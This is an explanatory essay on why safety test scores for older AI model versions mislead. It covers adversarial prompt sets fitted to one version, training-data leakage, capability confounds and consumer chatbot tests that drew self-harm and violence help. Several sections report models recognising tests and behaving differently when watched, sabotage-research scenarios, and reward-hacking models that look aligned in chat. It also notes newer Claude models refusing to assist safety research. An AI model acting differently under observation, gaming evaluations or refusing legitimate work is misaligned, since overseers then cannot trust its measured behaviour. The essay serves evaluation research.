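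Three runs per model are too few to establish the rise statistically. Every Gemma 3 run (32.9% to 35.2%) was above every Gemma 2 run (9.7% to 30.6%) and every Gemma 4 run (7.5% to 14.8%). But six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, two of which separate the groups completely, so the smallest possible p-value for comparing two models is 2/20, or 0.10. Mitra withdrew an earlier claim of significance in November 2026 and now calls the pattern directional. The grading is also shaky, because a larger model confirmed only 34 of the 46 harmful verdicts it rechecked. Still, Gemma 3 also had the highest rate, 11.3% against about 5% for the others, when Mitra sent 400 standard prompts without any search. The models grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters over the four generations, so the changes can't be attributed to newer safety training alone.

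*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger dataset, on insecure computer code. The researchers tested three successive releases from each of seven families, with smaller siblings where they existed, for 32 models in all. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks. The researchers checked whether each program worked and whether it withstood an attack aimed at a particular weakness. They were interested in how often a program worked but was not secure.

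They measured this gap in two ways. With one attempt per task, it is the share of programs that work but are insecure. With 50 attempts, it is the share of tasks for which a model produces at least one working program but no secure one. On the 50-attempt measure, three Chinese families had a significantly wider gap at their middle release than at their first:

| Family | Middle release compared with first | Newest release compared with first |
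|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +7.4 points | −3.3 points, not significant |
| Z.ai | +4.2 points | −7.7 points |
| Moonshot | +3.6 points | No significant change |

A study of only the first and newest releases would have missed the worsening in all three families. Testing only the middle release would have made the developer look worse than it did before or after. On the one-attempt measure, though, none of the three got significantly worse in the middle release, and all three had improved by the newest. Qwen's middle release was a model specialised for code, so its rise may partly reflect a change in the kind of product.

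Whether Google's models show a trend depends on the measure. On the first attempt, 69% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's programs worked, against 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share that both worked and were secure rose from about 38% to 66%, while the share that worked but were insecure stayed close to 30%.

OpenAI's gap on the first attempt shrank from 30 to 13 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol. All of that improvement had arrived by GPT-5, and the gap was slightly wider in Sol than in GPT-5. In the cheaper tier, GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 types of weakness that the researchers examined closely. An evaluator correcting an old OpenAI score would therefore need separate trends for the flagships and the small models.

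The right unit of time is also unclear. OpenAI's three flagships span 26 months and MiniMax's less than six, so the gap between releases can be anything from a few weeks to more than a year. Santos de Moura and colleagues report changes per release for that reason. They also warn that most of the models are newer than the benchmark and may have been trained on its tasks, which could exaggerate the improvement.

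An earlier study shows how much such findings depend on which families the researchers follow. In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on the same 119 tasks. The gap narrowed a little for GPT and Claude but not for Llama, and the researchers concluded that open-weight models were stagnating. But Llama was the only open-weight family they tested. In the later study, the gap narrowed significantly for all five open-weight families on at least one of the two measures.

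The first three versions in the Llama series had 70 billion parameters, but for the fourth, Cannavale and colleagues used the smaller Llama 4 Scout, partly because they lacked the computing power for the largest Llama 4 model.

### Why an average trend does not correct an old score

In the invented example, subtracting 20 points from A's old score gave the right answer because A had in fact improved by 20 points. Suppose instead that 20 points is only the industry's average improvement and that A's own record is unknown. Evaluators have A's old rate of 60% and B's current rate of 40%. After the correction they report a tie, whatever A has done since:

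| A's actual change over the year | A's current rate | Actual gap (A minus B) | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 points | 40% | 0 points | 0 points |
| −30 points | 30% | −10 points | 0 points |
| None | 60% | +20 points | 0 points |
| +10 points | 70% | +30 points | 0 points |

Leaving aside the error peculiar to each version, the general rule is:

corrected score − current score = (average trend − developer's own trend) × age of the tested version.

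The correction adds the most error when a developer has changed in the opposite direction from the average. In the last row, the uncorrected gap of 20 points is much closer to the true gap than the corrected one is. The error can go in either direction, because the same adjustment is too small for a developer that improved quickly and too large for one that did not improve.

Real model families do move in opposite directions. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested models that accept both text and images. Twenty-six professional testers wrote 726 prompts meant to draw harmful answers. Half the prompts were text only and half included an image. The researchers sent the prompts to four models and later to four successors, and people gave 82,256 ratings of how harmful the answers were.

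Attack success rose by 8 points for GPT and 10 for Claude, and fell by 5 for Qwen and 7 for Pixtral, a family from the French company Mistral. The average change was a rise of 1.5 points. The last column of the table adds that average to each older version's rate, as an evaluator correcting for age would:

| Older and newer version | Older | Newer | Older, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% | 10.5% |
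| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% | 27% | 20.5% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% | 40.5% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% | 63.5% |

The corrected and uncorrected rates both differ from the newer versions' rates by an average of 7.5 points, so the correction does not reduce the average error. This is a generous test, because the average used for the correction comes from the same successors whose rates it is meant to predict. An evaluator who had not tested those successors would have to use a trend from other models or another benchmark.

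By late 2025, the first round's rates were wrong for every family, but its ranking was still correct. Claude was the safest family in both rounds, with GPT second, Qwen third and Pixtral the least safe.

Mixing the rounds would have distorted the comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic, though. Claude led GPT by 10 points among the older versions and by 8 among the newer ones. A study that paired Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4o would have reported a tie, since both have a rate of 19%, and the outdated GPT version would have made OpenAI look better than it was. Pairing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with GPT-5 would have increased Claude's current lead from 8 to 18 points.

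Some of these changes are less certain than they appear in the table. GPT's overall increase came entirely from prompts with images, where its rate rose from 9% to 27%. Its rate on text-only prompts fell from 30% to 26%. The table uses rates from the paper's appendix, but the main text gives different rates for the first round. With those rates, Qwen barely changed, and GPT and Claude increased more than in the table. The raters also changed between rounds, from a group of 17 to a group of 12. Pixtral Large is a much bigger model than Pixtral 12B, so that pair differs in tier as well as age.

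Refusals affect these results, as they did in the hospital study. Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's low rates largely to how often it declined to answer, and the newer Claude and GPT models declined less often than their predecessors. Some of the rise in attack success may come from making the models less reluctant to answer in general, which many users would consider an improvement.

### What an evaluator can say about direction

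Newer versions often do better than their predecessors, but the size of the improvement can differ several times over between model families. *V3AST-Bench* (2026) compares coding agents on identical combinations of task and agent software. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no security failure in 227 combinations where Opus 4.6 had failed, and the reverse happened in seven. For two Qwen models of the same size, the counts were 310 and five. GPT-5.6 Sol also improved on GPT-5.5, but by less. In combinations where both versions from a family failed at least once, the average share of failed runs fell from 93.6% to 89.0% for GPT and from 95.0% to 76.6% for Opus.

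Results from other tests are less encouraging. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the misalignment rate fell in five of nine successors and rose in four. Giskard, a company that sells AI testing, benchmarks more than 50 models. Its *In-depth Analysis* describes recent models as generally safer but finds no such progress on misinformation, factual accuracy or resistance to attacks that disguise a request by encoding it. In an earlier round, Giskard (2025) reported that some newer models did no better than predecessors from a year and a half before. Giskard has a commercial interest in finding that models still need testing, but its uneven results fit what the academic studies found.

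Part of any measured trend may also be unrelated to the models' safety. Studies of real use face this problem because newer models answer later conversations, when users may be asking different things. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) sorts 14,420 conversations by the model that answered and acknowledges that it cannot "fully separate the model from the moment". Laboratory tests avoid this problem by using fixed prompts, but their trends can also mislead if newer models learned the test in training or recognise it as a test.

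These findings can support a warning about the likely direction of an error if they concern the same model family and the same kind of behaviour. An evaluator with an old GPT score on plainly harmful instructions to a robot could reasonably warn that it probably makes OpenAI's current models look worse than they are, since GPT's violation rate fell steadily on that test. An evaluator with GPT-4o's score on attacks that use images should warn that it probably makes the current models look better than they are. The findings don't justify changing either score. If the comparison depends on how large the difference is, the evaluator has to test the newer version.

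## Why the same test may not measure old and new versions alike

When evaluators run the same test on an old and a new version, the difference in score may not reflect a difference in safety. The evaluators may have collected their prompts by attacking the old version. The test may have appeared in the new version's training data, or the new version may be better at recognising it as a test. The new version may also be more capable in general, which raises some safety scores and lowers others.

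### Prompts fitted to one version

Testers often build a set of adversarial prompts by attacking a model until it misbehaves and keeping the prompts that worked. The set then covers that version's weaknesses and leaves out prompts that would have worked only on another version.

In its 2025 exchange of tests with Anthropic, OpenAI used a set of this kind to measure whether models follow the system prompt when a user's messages conflict with it. The user messages came from people working with "specific models and versions", and OpenAI replayed them exactly to the other models. It warned that the comparison was not like-for-like, because the other models might have weaknesses that these messages didn't expose. It also said the Claude models' small lead over o3 on this test was to be expected.

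In a multi-turn test, the tester's second message usually responds to the model's first answer. If evaluators replay the conversation on a version that answers differently, the second message may no longer make sense, and the attack can fail for a reason unrelated to safety.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Out of 1,000 possible prompts, an old version fails on 100 and a new version also fails on 100, but only 30 of these are the same. The two versions are equally vulnerable. Testers who collect prompts from one version's failures and replay them on both would find:

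| Source of the prompts | Old version fails on | New version fails on |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of the old version | 100% | 30% |
| Failures of the new version | 30% | 100% |

Testers who had only the first row would report a large improvement. In practice, some of that apparent improvement would show up even if they re-tested the old version, because its answers vary from run to run and it wouldn't fail on every prompt again.

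This can happen within a model family too. When OpenAI tested o1-preview in 2024, its human testers wrote most of their jailbreaks against earlier versions of o1-preview and o1-mini, then re-ran them on o1-preview and GPT-4o. If OpenAI had fixed those weaknesses in the meantime, the later version would have looked more robust than it was against new attacks. Mitra found that attacks seldom carry over from one Gemma generation to another, which suggests that a successor can resist an old set of attacks and still be easy to attack with new ones.

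To detect the problem, evaluators can search for attacks on each version separately, using the same methods and budget, and then test each version on the prompts found for the other to fill in both rows of the table. If they find as many weaknesses in the new version as in the old one, the improvement on the old prompts came from how the testers chose those prompts.

Automatic graders can also be more accurate on one version than another. On a jailbreak test of 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large sample of the errors and concluded that most of this gap came from the grader. It tended to misjudge answers that redirected a request instead of bluntly refusing, and it made more of these mistakes on the Claude models. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition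 Drift in Language Models*, argues that a grader's biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison as long as they are the same for both. But they may differ if a newer version declines requests in a different style. Evaluators can check this by having people grade a sample of answers from each version and comparing the grader's error rates.

### Tests that a newer version may have met in training

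Once researchers publish a test, its prompts can end up in the training data of later models, along with papers and posts that discuss them. A version trained before publication can't have learned from them. A newer version may therefore behave well in the published scenarios without behaving better elsewhere.

The clearest measurements of leakage come from tests of capability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that 96% of the test examples in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, had leaked. To find out how much a model's average score depended on leaked examples, the researchers recalculated the score with all of those examples marked wrong. Two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base, lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points. Widespread leakage can therefore have little effect on a particular model's results.

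Evaluators could do the same with a safety test by counting every leaked scenario as a violation. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 5 of 100 scenarios, and 20 of the 95 it passed had leaked. Without the leak, its violation rate would be between 5% and 25%, provided that seeing a scenario in training never made the model behave worse.

Checking whether test material appeared in a model's training data requires access to that data. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) compared two agent-safety tests, ASB and AgentHarm, with the fine-tuning data for its own model and found no shared passages of ten words or more. *HARC* (2026) found that one safety-training dataset covered the same topics as its attack tests but contained none of the exact prompts. Both checks covered only added training data that the researchers could inspect, not everything the underlying models had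 learned from. Many developers keep their training data secret, as *SDEval* (2025) points out, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison for most commercial models.

A search for exact matches can also miss a lot of material related to a test. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, discussions and synthetic data based on a test may remain after a developer removes the original questions.

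For safety tests, training on material similar to the test may matter more than memorising its prompts. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become misaligned beyond those tasks. Further safety training with chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. A successor trained this way would show a real improvement in chat, which an evaluator could easily mistake for a general improvement.

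None of these studies shows that a commercial model did better on a published safety test because it had been trained on that test. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argues that contamination posed little significant risk to the company's alignment assessment. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the assessment was. Sensitivity matters because a model can score well on a test too weak to detect misalignment, even if it was never trained on that test.

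Outsiders can still look for signs of exposure by writing private scenarios of the same kind and running both sets on both versions:

effect of exposure ≈ (fall in violations on the published set) − (fall on the private set).

If the rate falls from 40% to 15% on the published scenarios but only from 40% to 30% on the private ones, 15 points of the 25-point drop are specific to the published set. The old version scored the same on both sets, which suggests they were about equally hard. This comparison can't show whether the new version trained on the scenarios themselves or on something close to them, but either way the published score exaggerates the improvement.

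### Versions that recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would with a real user. For a given version,

measured rate = s × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it does not),

where s is the share of runs in which it recognises the test. Suppose two versions both break a rule in 30% of runs that seem real to them and in 5% of runs they recognise as tests. If the old version recognises 20% of the runs and the new one 60%, the measured rates are 25% and 15%. The ten-point improvement would come entirely from better recognition.

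The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared test recognition across several Claude versions. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) put models in the role of a research assistant inside an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5, and searched the transcripts for any mention that the scenario might be a test.

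Sonnet 4.5 mentioned one in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for the newer Opus 4.5 snapshot were 12.7% and 17.1%. Opus 4.1, the oldest of the three Claude models, generally had lower rates than both, so mentions rose from Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.5 and then fell in Opus 4.5. GPT-5 had a rate of zero, but AISI couldn't read its reasoning, so that figure isn't comparable with the others.

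How often a model mentions testing is not a reliable measure of how well it can recognise a test. When asked directly to tell sabotage tests from records of AISI's own everyday coding work, Opus 4.5 did two to three percentage points better than Sonnet 4.5 in some settings, even though it had mentioned testing about half as often. An evaluator who measured awareness by mentions would have concluded that the newer version was less aware.

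Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured recognition more broadly in *EvalDetectBench*. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In every closed model family, the newest version did best. The three OpenAI models scored 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83 in order of release, and the three Anthropic models scored 0.76, 0.88 and 0.89. But the Anthropic series runs from the small Haiku to the large Opus, so part of the increase may come from tier rather than release date.

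A test can also work better on some model versions than on others. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. Using one fixed set of questions for all models lowered scores by up to 0.08, more than the difference between the oldest and newest OpenAI models, so the researchers selected questions separately for each model.

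It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) reports that a form of training meant to reduce scheming did so substantially, but that part of the improvement reflected the models' awareness of being tested. Kaplan cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found little effect on reasoning models' behaviour when the models say they are being tested. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse in a simulation if it realises that its actions have no real consequences, so recognising more tests doesn't always make a newer version look safer.

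AISI's study can't settle the question because its researchers found no sabotage by any of the models. But it does show another way that one test can measure versions differently. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the safety research, while Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 refused much less often. A model that refuses the work has less opportunity to sabotage it, so finding no sabotage is weaker evidence about the two newer Claude models than the number of scenarios suggests.

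Evaluators can at least measure how often each version recognises that it is being tested, by searching transcripts for mentions of testing and by asking the model directly, and report this next to the safety score. If recognition rose sharply between versions, they should be reluctant to treat a lower violation rate as an improvement. Developers can also alter the internal signals linked to recognition and check whether behaviour changes, but this requires access to the model's internals. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

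### Scores that rise or fall with general capability

A newer version may pass a safety test because it knows more or reasons better. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how common this was. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and calculated the weighted sum that best captured the differences between models, known as the first principal component:

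capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂.

Each z is a model's standardised score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores. The researchers then calculated the Spearman correlation between capability and each safety test, with every test arranged so that a higher score meant safer:

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
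|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability test does. Ren and colleagues used the word "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as safety progress.

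A successor's higher score on ETHICS is mostly what one would expect from a more capable model, so it is weak evidence about its developer's alignment work. But on the sycophancy test, more capable models tended to do worse, so a successor that only matched its predecessor would have done better than that trend predicts.

Some of these capability gains are still useful. If a hospital robot harms fewer patients because it understands instructions better, the patients still benefit. But the cause of the improvement matters when evaluators want to credit a company's safety work or predict how a model will behave when its capabilities are used for harm.

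Later work on agents complicates the pattern. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that several benchmarks found more misbehaviour or greater vulnerability to attack in more capable models. AgentHarm asks agents to carry out harmful multi-step tasks, and its main score counts how much of each task an agent completes. An older version that tries but lacks the skill to make progress can therefore look as safe as one that refuses.

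In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran AgentHarm on 18 models that also completed two other agent-safety tests. Llama 3.1 8B had the safest score, 0.89 out of 1, and ranked second from bottom on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.78, while its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, scored only 0.39. The newer model may have refused less often, carried out harmful jobs more competently, or both. Evaluators would have to count refusals and failed attempts separately to find out.

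The scoring method can also determine how closely a test's results follow capability. In R-Judge, a model reads records of other agents' actions and decides whether each was safe. Wang and colleagues found that balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The share of safe records that a model correctly labeled safe had a correlation of only 0.16. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on F1, R-Judge's headline measure, which is higher than five of the 21 models scored. A new version could therefore outscore its predecessor by labeling more records unsafe, even if it was worse at telling safe records from unsafe ones.

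One possible check is to plot safety against capability for many models and see whether a new version is safer than its capability would predict. A handful of versions isn't enough for this. Wang and colleagues' correlation was 0.85 with nine models but fell to 0.16 when they tested more. They also saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), which disappeared when they tested 18.

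A second safety test may not confirm the result of the first, even if both have the same label. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label ranked models fairly consistently, while tests labelled as measuring refusal or bias often did not. The researchers say a concept such as bias may have several distinct parts, so they don't treat the inconsistency as proof of bad design. A newer version of a model can therefore improve on one refusal test and not on another.

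### What fresh scenarios solve

Always testing the newest versions avoids outdated results but can make two of these problems worse. Published tests have had the most time to enter the newest models' training data, and the newest models in Li and colleagues' sample were also the best at recognising tests. An evaluator who switches from an older model to the latest one on a well-known public test may therefore go from underrating the developer's safety to overrating it.

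A better design is to write new scenarios, keep them private until testing ends, and run them on every developer's old and new versions in the same period. No version can have trained on the scenarios themselves, and none benefits from the use of prompts collected by attacking a different version. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) lists encrypted benchmarks and one-shot test releases among the proposed remedies for leaks. Publishing the scenarios after a single use would let other researchers inspect them, but each round would need a new set. New scenarios can also test behaviour that developers haven't concentrated on. OpenAI said it valued Anthropic's tests of subjects such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior" because they went beyond the areas it prioritised internally.

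It is harder to stop models from recognizing a test. AISI built a realistic imitation of a coding assistant's working environment and ran ordinary tasks in it. Even the Claude model that was best at telling the results from real use was right only 62% of the time, not far above chance. But the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the work was unusually sensitive. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* concludes that the task itself can still make models aware that they are being tested. Rewording a test won't help much if a model would rarely meet the situation in real use.

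New scenarios can be fitted to particular versions too. AISI designed its safety-research tasks partly from conversations with Sonnet 4.5 and an early form of Opus 4.5, choosing subjects that drew unusual behaviour from them. These two models later refused most often. The difference from Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 may be real, but the choice of subjects probably made it larger. To avoid this, evaluators could draw ideas equally from all the versions they compare or from none.

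Fresh scenarios don't correct for differences in capability, and evaluators can run them only on versions they can still access. Outsiders can no longer run new tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, because it has been retired. They can only compare its old scores with a successor's results on the old test, despite the problems with that comparison.

Even with good scenarios, evaluators need to know how much two sets of results would differ if nothing had changed. Kaplan recommends testing the same version twice, comparing versions question by question, and stating how large a change the test could have missed. In his experiments on two small open models, most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers, so adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would have.

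Kaplan also found that reasoning can hide a change in a model. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice until more than three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. He therefore advises testing models with reasoning on and off. Some newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, always reason. A fair comparison with an older version would then need reasoning on for both, and could miss a change of this kind.

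## Tests of consumer chatbots and the systems actually served

Campaign groups and journalists test chatbots to find out what the public, and children in particular, can get from them. When the results are bad, the company often replies that it has since replaced or improved the version tested. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the new version would do better on the same test.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4o on the same 120 prompts

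The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, announced one such result on 14 October 2025, about two months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that CCDH sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. CCDH judged 63 of GPT-5's answers (53%) and 52 of GPT-4o's (43%) to be harmful.

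Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that, for example, GPT-4o refused to write a fictional suicide note addressed to a user's parents, while GPT-5 agreed. When CCDH asked for the most common methods of self-harm, GPT-5 listed six, and GPT-4o told the user to get help.

CCDH blamed safe completions, the training method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. A model trained this way doesn't have to choose between complying and refusing, so it may give a limited answer where an older model would have refused. For example, GPT-5 offered to help with the suicide note "in a safe and creative way". Some of the measured difference may therefore depend on whether the grader counts partial help as harm, but that hardly excuses providing a list of self-harm methods.

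OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, was safer and more helpful than o3. CCDH compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Both findings could be correct, because the two comparisons used different predecessors and different prompts.

The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is about nine percentage points. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the usual test would give

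z = (0.525 − 0.433) / √(0.479 × 0.521 × (1/120 + 1/120)) ≈ 1.4,

where 0.479 is the harmful share of all 240 answers. Two equally harmful models would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse. The 95% interval for the gap runs from GPT-5 being 3 points better to 22 points worse. A large improvement over GPT-4o on these prompts is therefore unlikely too.

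But the samples weren't independent, because both models received the same prompts. A paired test ignores the prompts on which both models gave a harmful answer or neither did. It uses b, the number on which only GPT-5 did, and c, the number on which only GPT-4o did:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

The totals fix b − c at 11 but leave b + c open. These are some of the possibilities:

| Only GPT-5 harmful (b) | Only GPT-4o harmful (c) | z |
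|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 18 | 7 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 19 | 1.6 |
| 63 | 52 | 1.0 |

Researchers usually treat a z above about 2 as statistically significant, so the same totals of 63 and 52 could be strong evidence or hardly any, and readers need the prompt-by-prompt results to tell which. Landymore's examples all belong in the first column, but a journalist reporting that GPT-5 is worse will naturally choose such examples.

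### OpenAI's reply to the comparison

OpenAI told The Guardian that the study did not reflect changes it had made to ChatGPT in early October. It listed parental controls, automatic routing to safer models, and an updated GPT-5 model that was better at detecting distress. It also said CCDH had used the API instead of ChatGPT itself, which supposedly has more safeguards.

If CCDH did use the API, it did not test the product it criticised. MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) describes CCDH's claim as being about GPT-5 "when integrated into ChatGPT". Routing and parental controls are features of ChatGPT, so an API test would have missed them even in November. The result would still matter to users of other companies' apps built on the API.

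Consumer chatbots can give harmful answers despite their extra safeguards. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) tested the API and consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and the consumer version of Meta AI, with 420 multi-step attacks in all. Rates of harmful answers ranged from under 2% for the most resistant API version to about two-thirds for the most permissive consumer version. These two systems may belong to different companies, and Meta AI had no public API at the time, so the two rates can't be used to compare a company's chatbot with its own API.

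OpenAI's other point, about the October update, is a fair objection to describing the results in the present tense. However, people had been using GPT-5 since August, and the update doesn't affect the charge that the model OpenAI launched then was no safer than GPT-4o. Landymore reports no new score on the 120 prompts from either side. Running the prompts through ChatGPT after the update would have tested both of OpenAI's objections.

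### Ten chatbots tested by CNN and CCDH

CCDH's next large test, conducted with CNN, used consumer products. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers set up accounts as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025. They used 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. In each, the supposed teenager showed signs of planning violence and then asked about targets and weapons.

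Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Perplexity helped in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of responses. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases.

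Gizmodo fairly called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour, but the largest differences between chatbots are too big for chance to explain. Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026) mentions hundreds of tests. Even if each scenario counted only once, helping in all 18 would be hard to reconcile with a true rate below about 85%. Smaller differences are much less certain, because 18 scenarios cover only a few of the ways such a conversation could go.

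CCDH's summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, names products such as ChatGPT and Google Gemini instead of model versions, so the results are hard to match to particular models. OpenAI released both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 during the testing period. The score for ChatGPT may therefore combine answers from two or three versions.

CNN and CCDH published the results in March 2026, more than two months after testing ended. Google and OpenAI replied that they had newer models, and Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem. None of these accounts mentions anyone repeating the 18 scenarios on the newer models, so the claims of improvement were supported only by the companies' own statements.

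### What the "since updated" reply has to show

The reply contains a short argument:

1. The company has replaced the version that the evaluators tested.
2. The replacement behaves better on the kind of request they tested.

Therefore the results make the current product look worse than it is.

Companies can usually prove with a release date that a newer version has replaced the one tested. They often support the claim that the newer version does better only with their own tests or a list of new features. Unless that claim is established, nobody outside the company knows how the current product would do. It might even do worse, as Ford and colleagues' image tests showed.

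A company that releases a new version every few months can say that almost any study is out of date. The CNN test took up to two months, and publication took at least another two. If that were enough to dismiss a result, no outside test of that length could count against such a company.

In August 2025, OpenAI had already answered Anthropic's findings about GPT-4o by pointing to GPT-5. Two months later, CCDH found no sign that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o on CCDH's test prompts. But those prompts asked about self-harm and eating disorders, while Anthropic had tested misuse such as bomb-making, so OpenAI may have been right about the behaviour Anthropic measured.

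Evaluators who write that a chatbot "helps teenagers plan attacks" need to check this shortly before publication, because the claim is about the present. A company that says it has fixed the problem also needs evidence, and it could run the same test if the evaluators share it. But if they share every prompt, the company can fix the chatbot's responses to those prompts and nothing else. One solution is to share half of the prompts, let the company respond, and then run the other half on the updated product.

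Evaluators can also include a model's predecessor from the start. ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, ran both GPT-4o and GPT-5 as comparison models in its test of 17 open-source models. Readers can then see how much OpenAI's result depends on the version, though not how the next update will affect it.

### ChatGPT before and after its teen version

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested an update directly. OpenAI announced the update, ChatGPT for Teens, on 18 August 2026 and promised stronger safety protections. The update is a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features rather than a separate model. ChatGPT applies them to accounts it identifies as belonging to users aged 13 to 17.

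Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports two rounds of ChatGPT tests on teen accounts. The organisation ran the first round between 13 July and 17 August. Between 25 August and 28 September, it ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, after confirming that the new mode was on. It ran more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half in each period.

The most useful comparison concerns mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 prompts warranted referring the user to help. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account, ChatGPT's answers to those 201 prompts changed as follows:

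| The answer included | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

If the answers before and after were independent samples, the 95% interval for the change in hotline referrals would be a fall of 1 to about 19 points. For referrals to any of the three resources, it would run from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 5, so the three-point drop could easily be chance. As with CCDH's test, a paired analysis could be more precise.

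The averages combine very different changes. On depression prompts, the share of answers naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. On substance use prompts, it rose from 4% to 58%. Expert reviewers found much of the advice after the launch clinically sound and some of it better than before. ChatGPT refused sexual role-play in both periods. But the share of crisis answers that contained a question, such as whether the user was in immediate danger, fell from nearly all before the launch to 13% afterwards.

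This design deals with the reply that the product has since been updated, because it measures the update. The organisation published its report on 6 October, according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk*, eight days after testing ended. OpenAI publicly objected to the method, not the age of the version.

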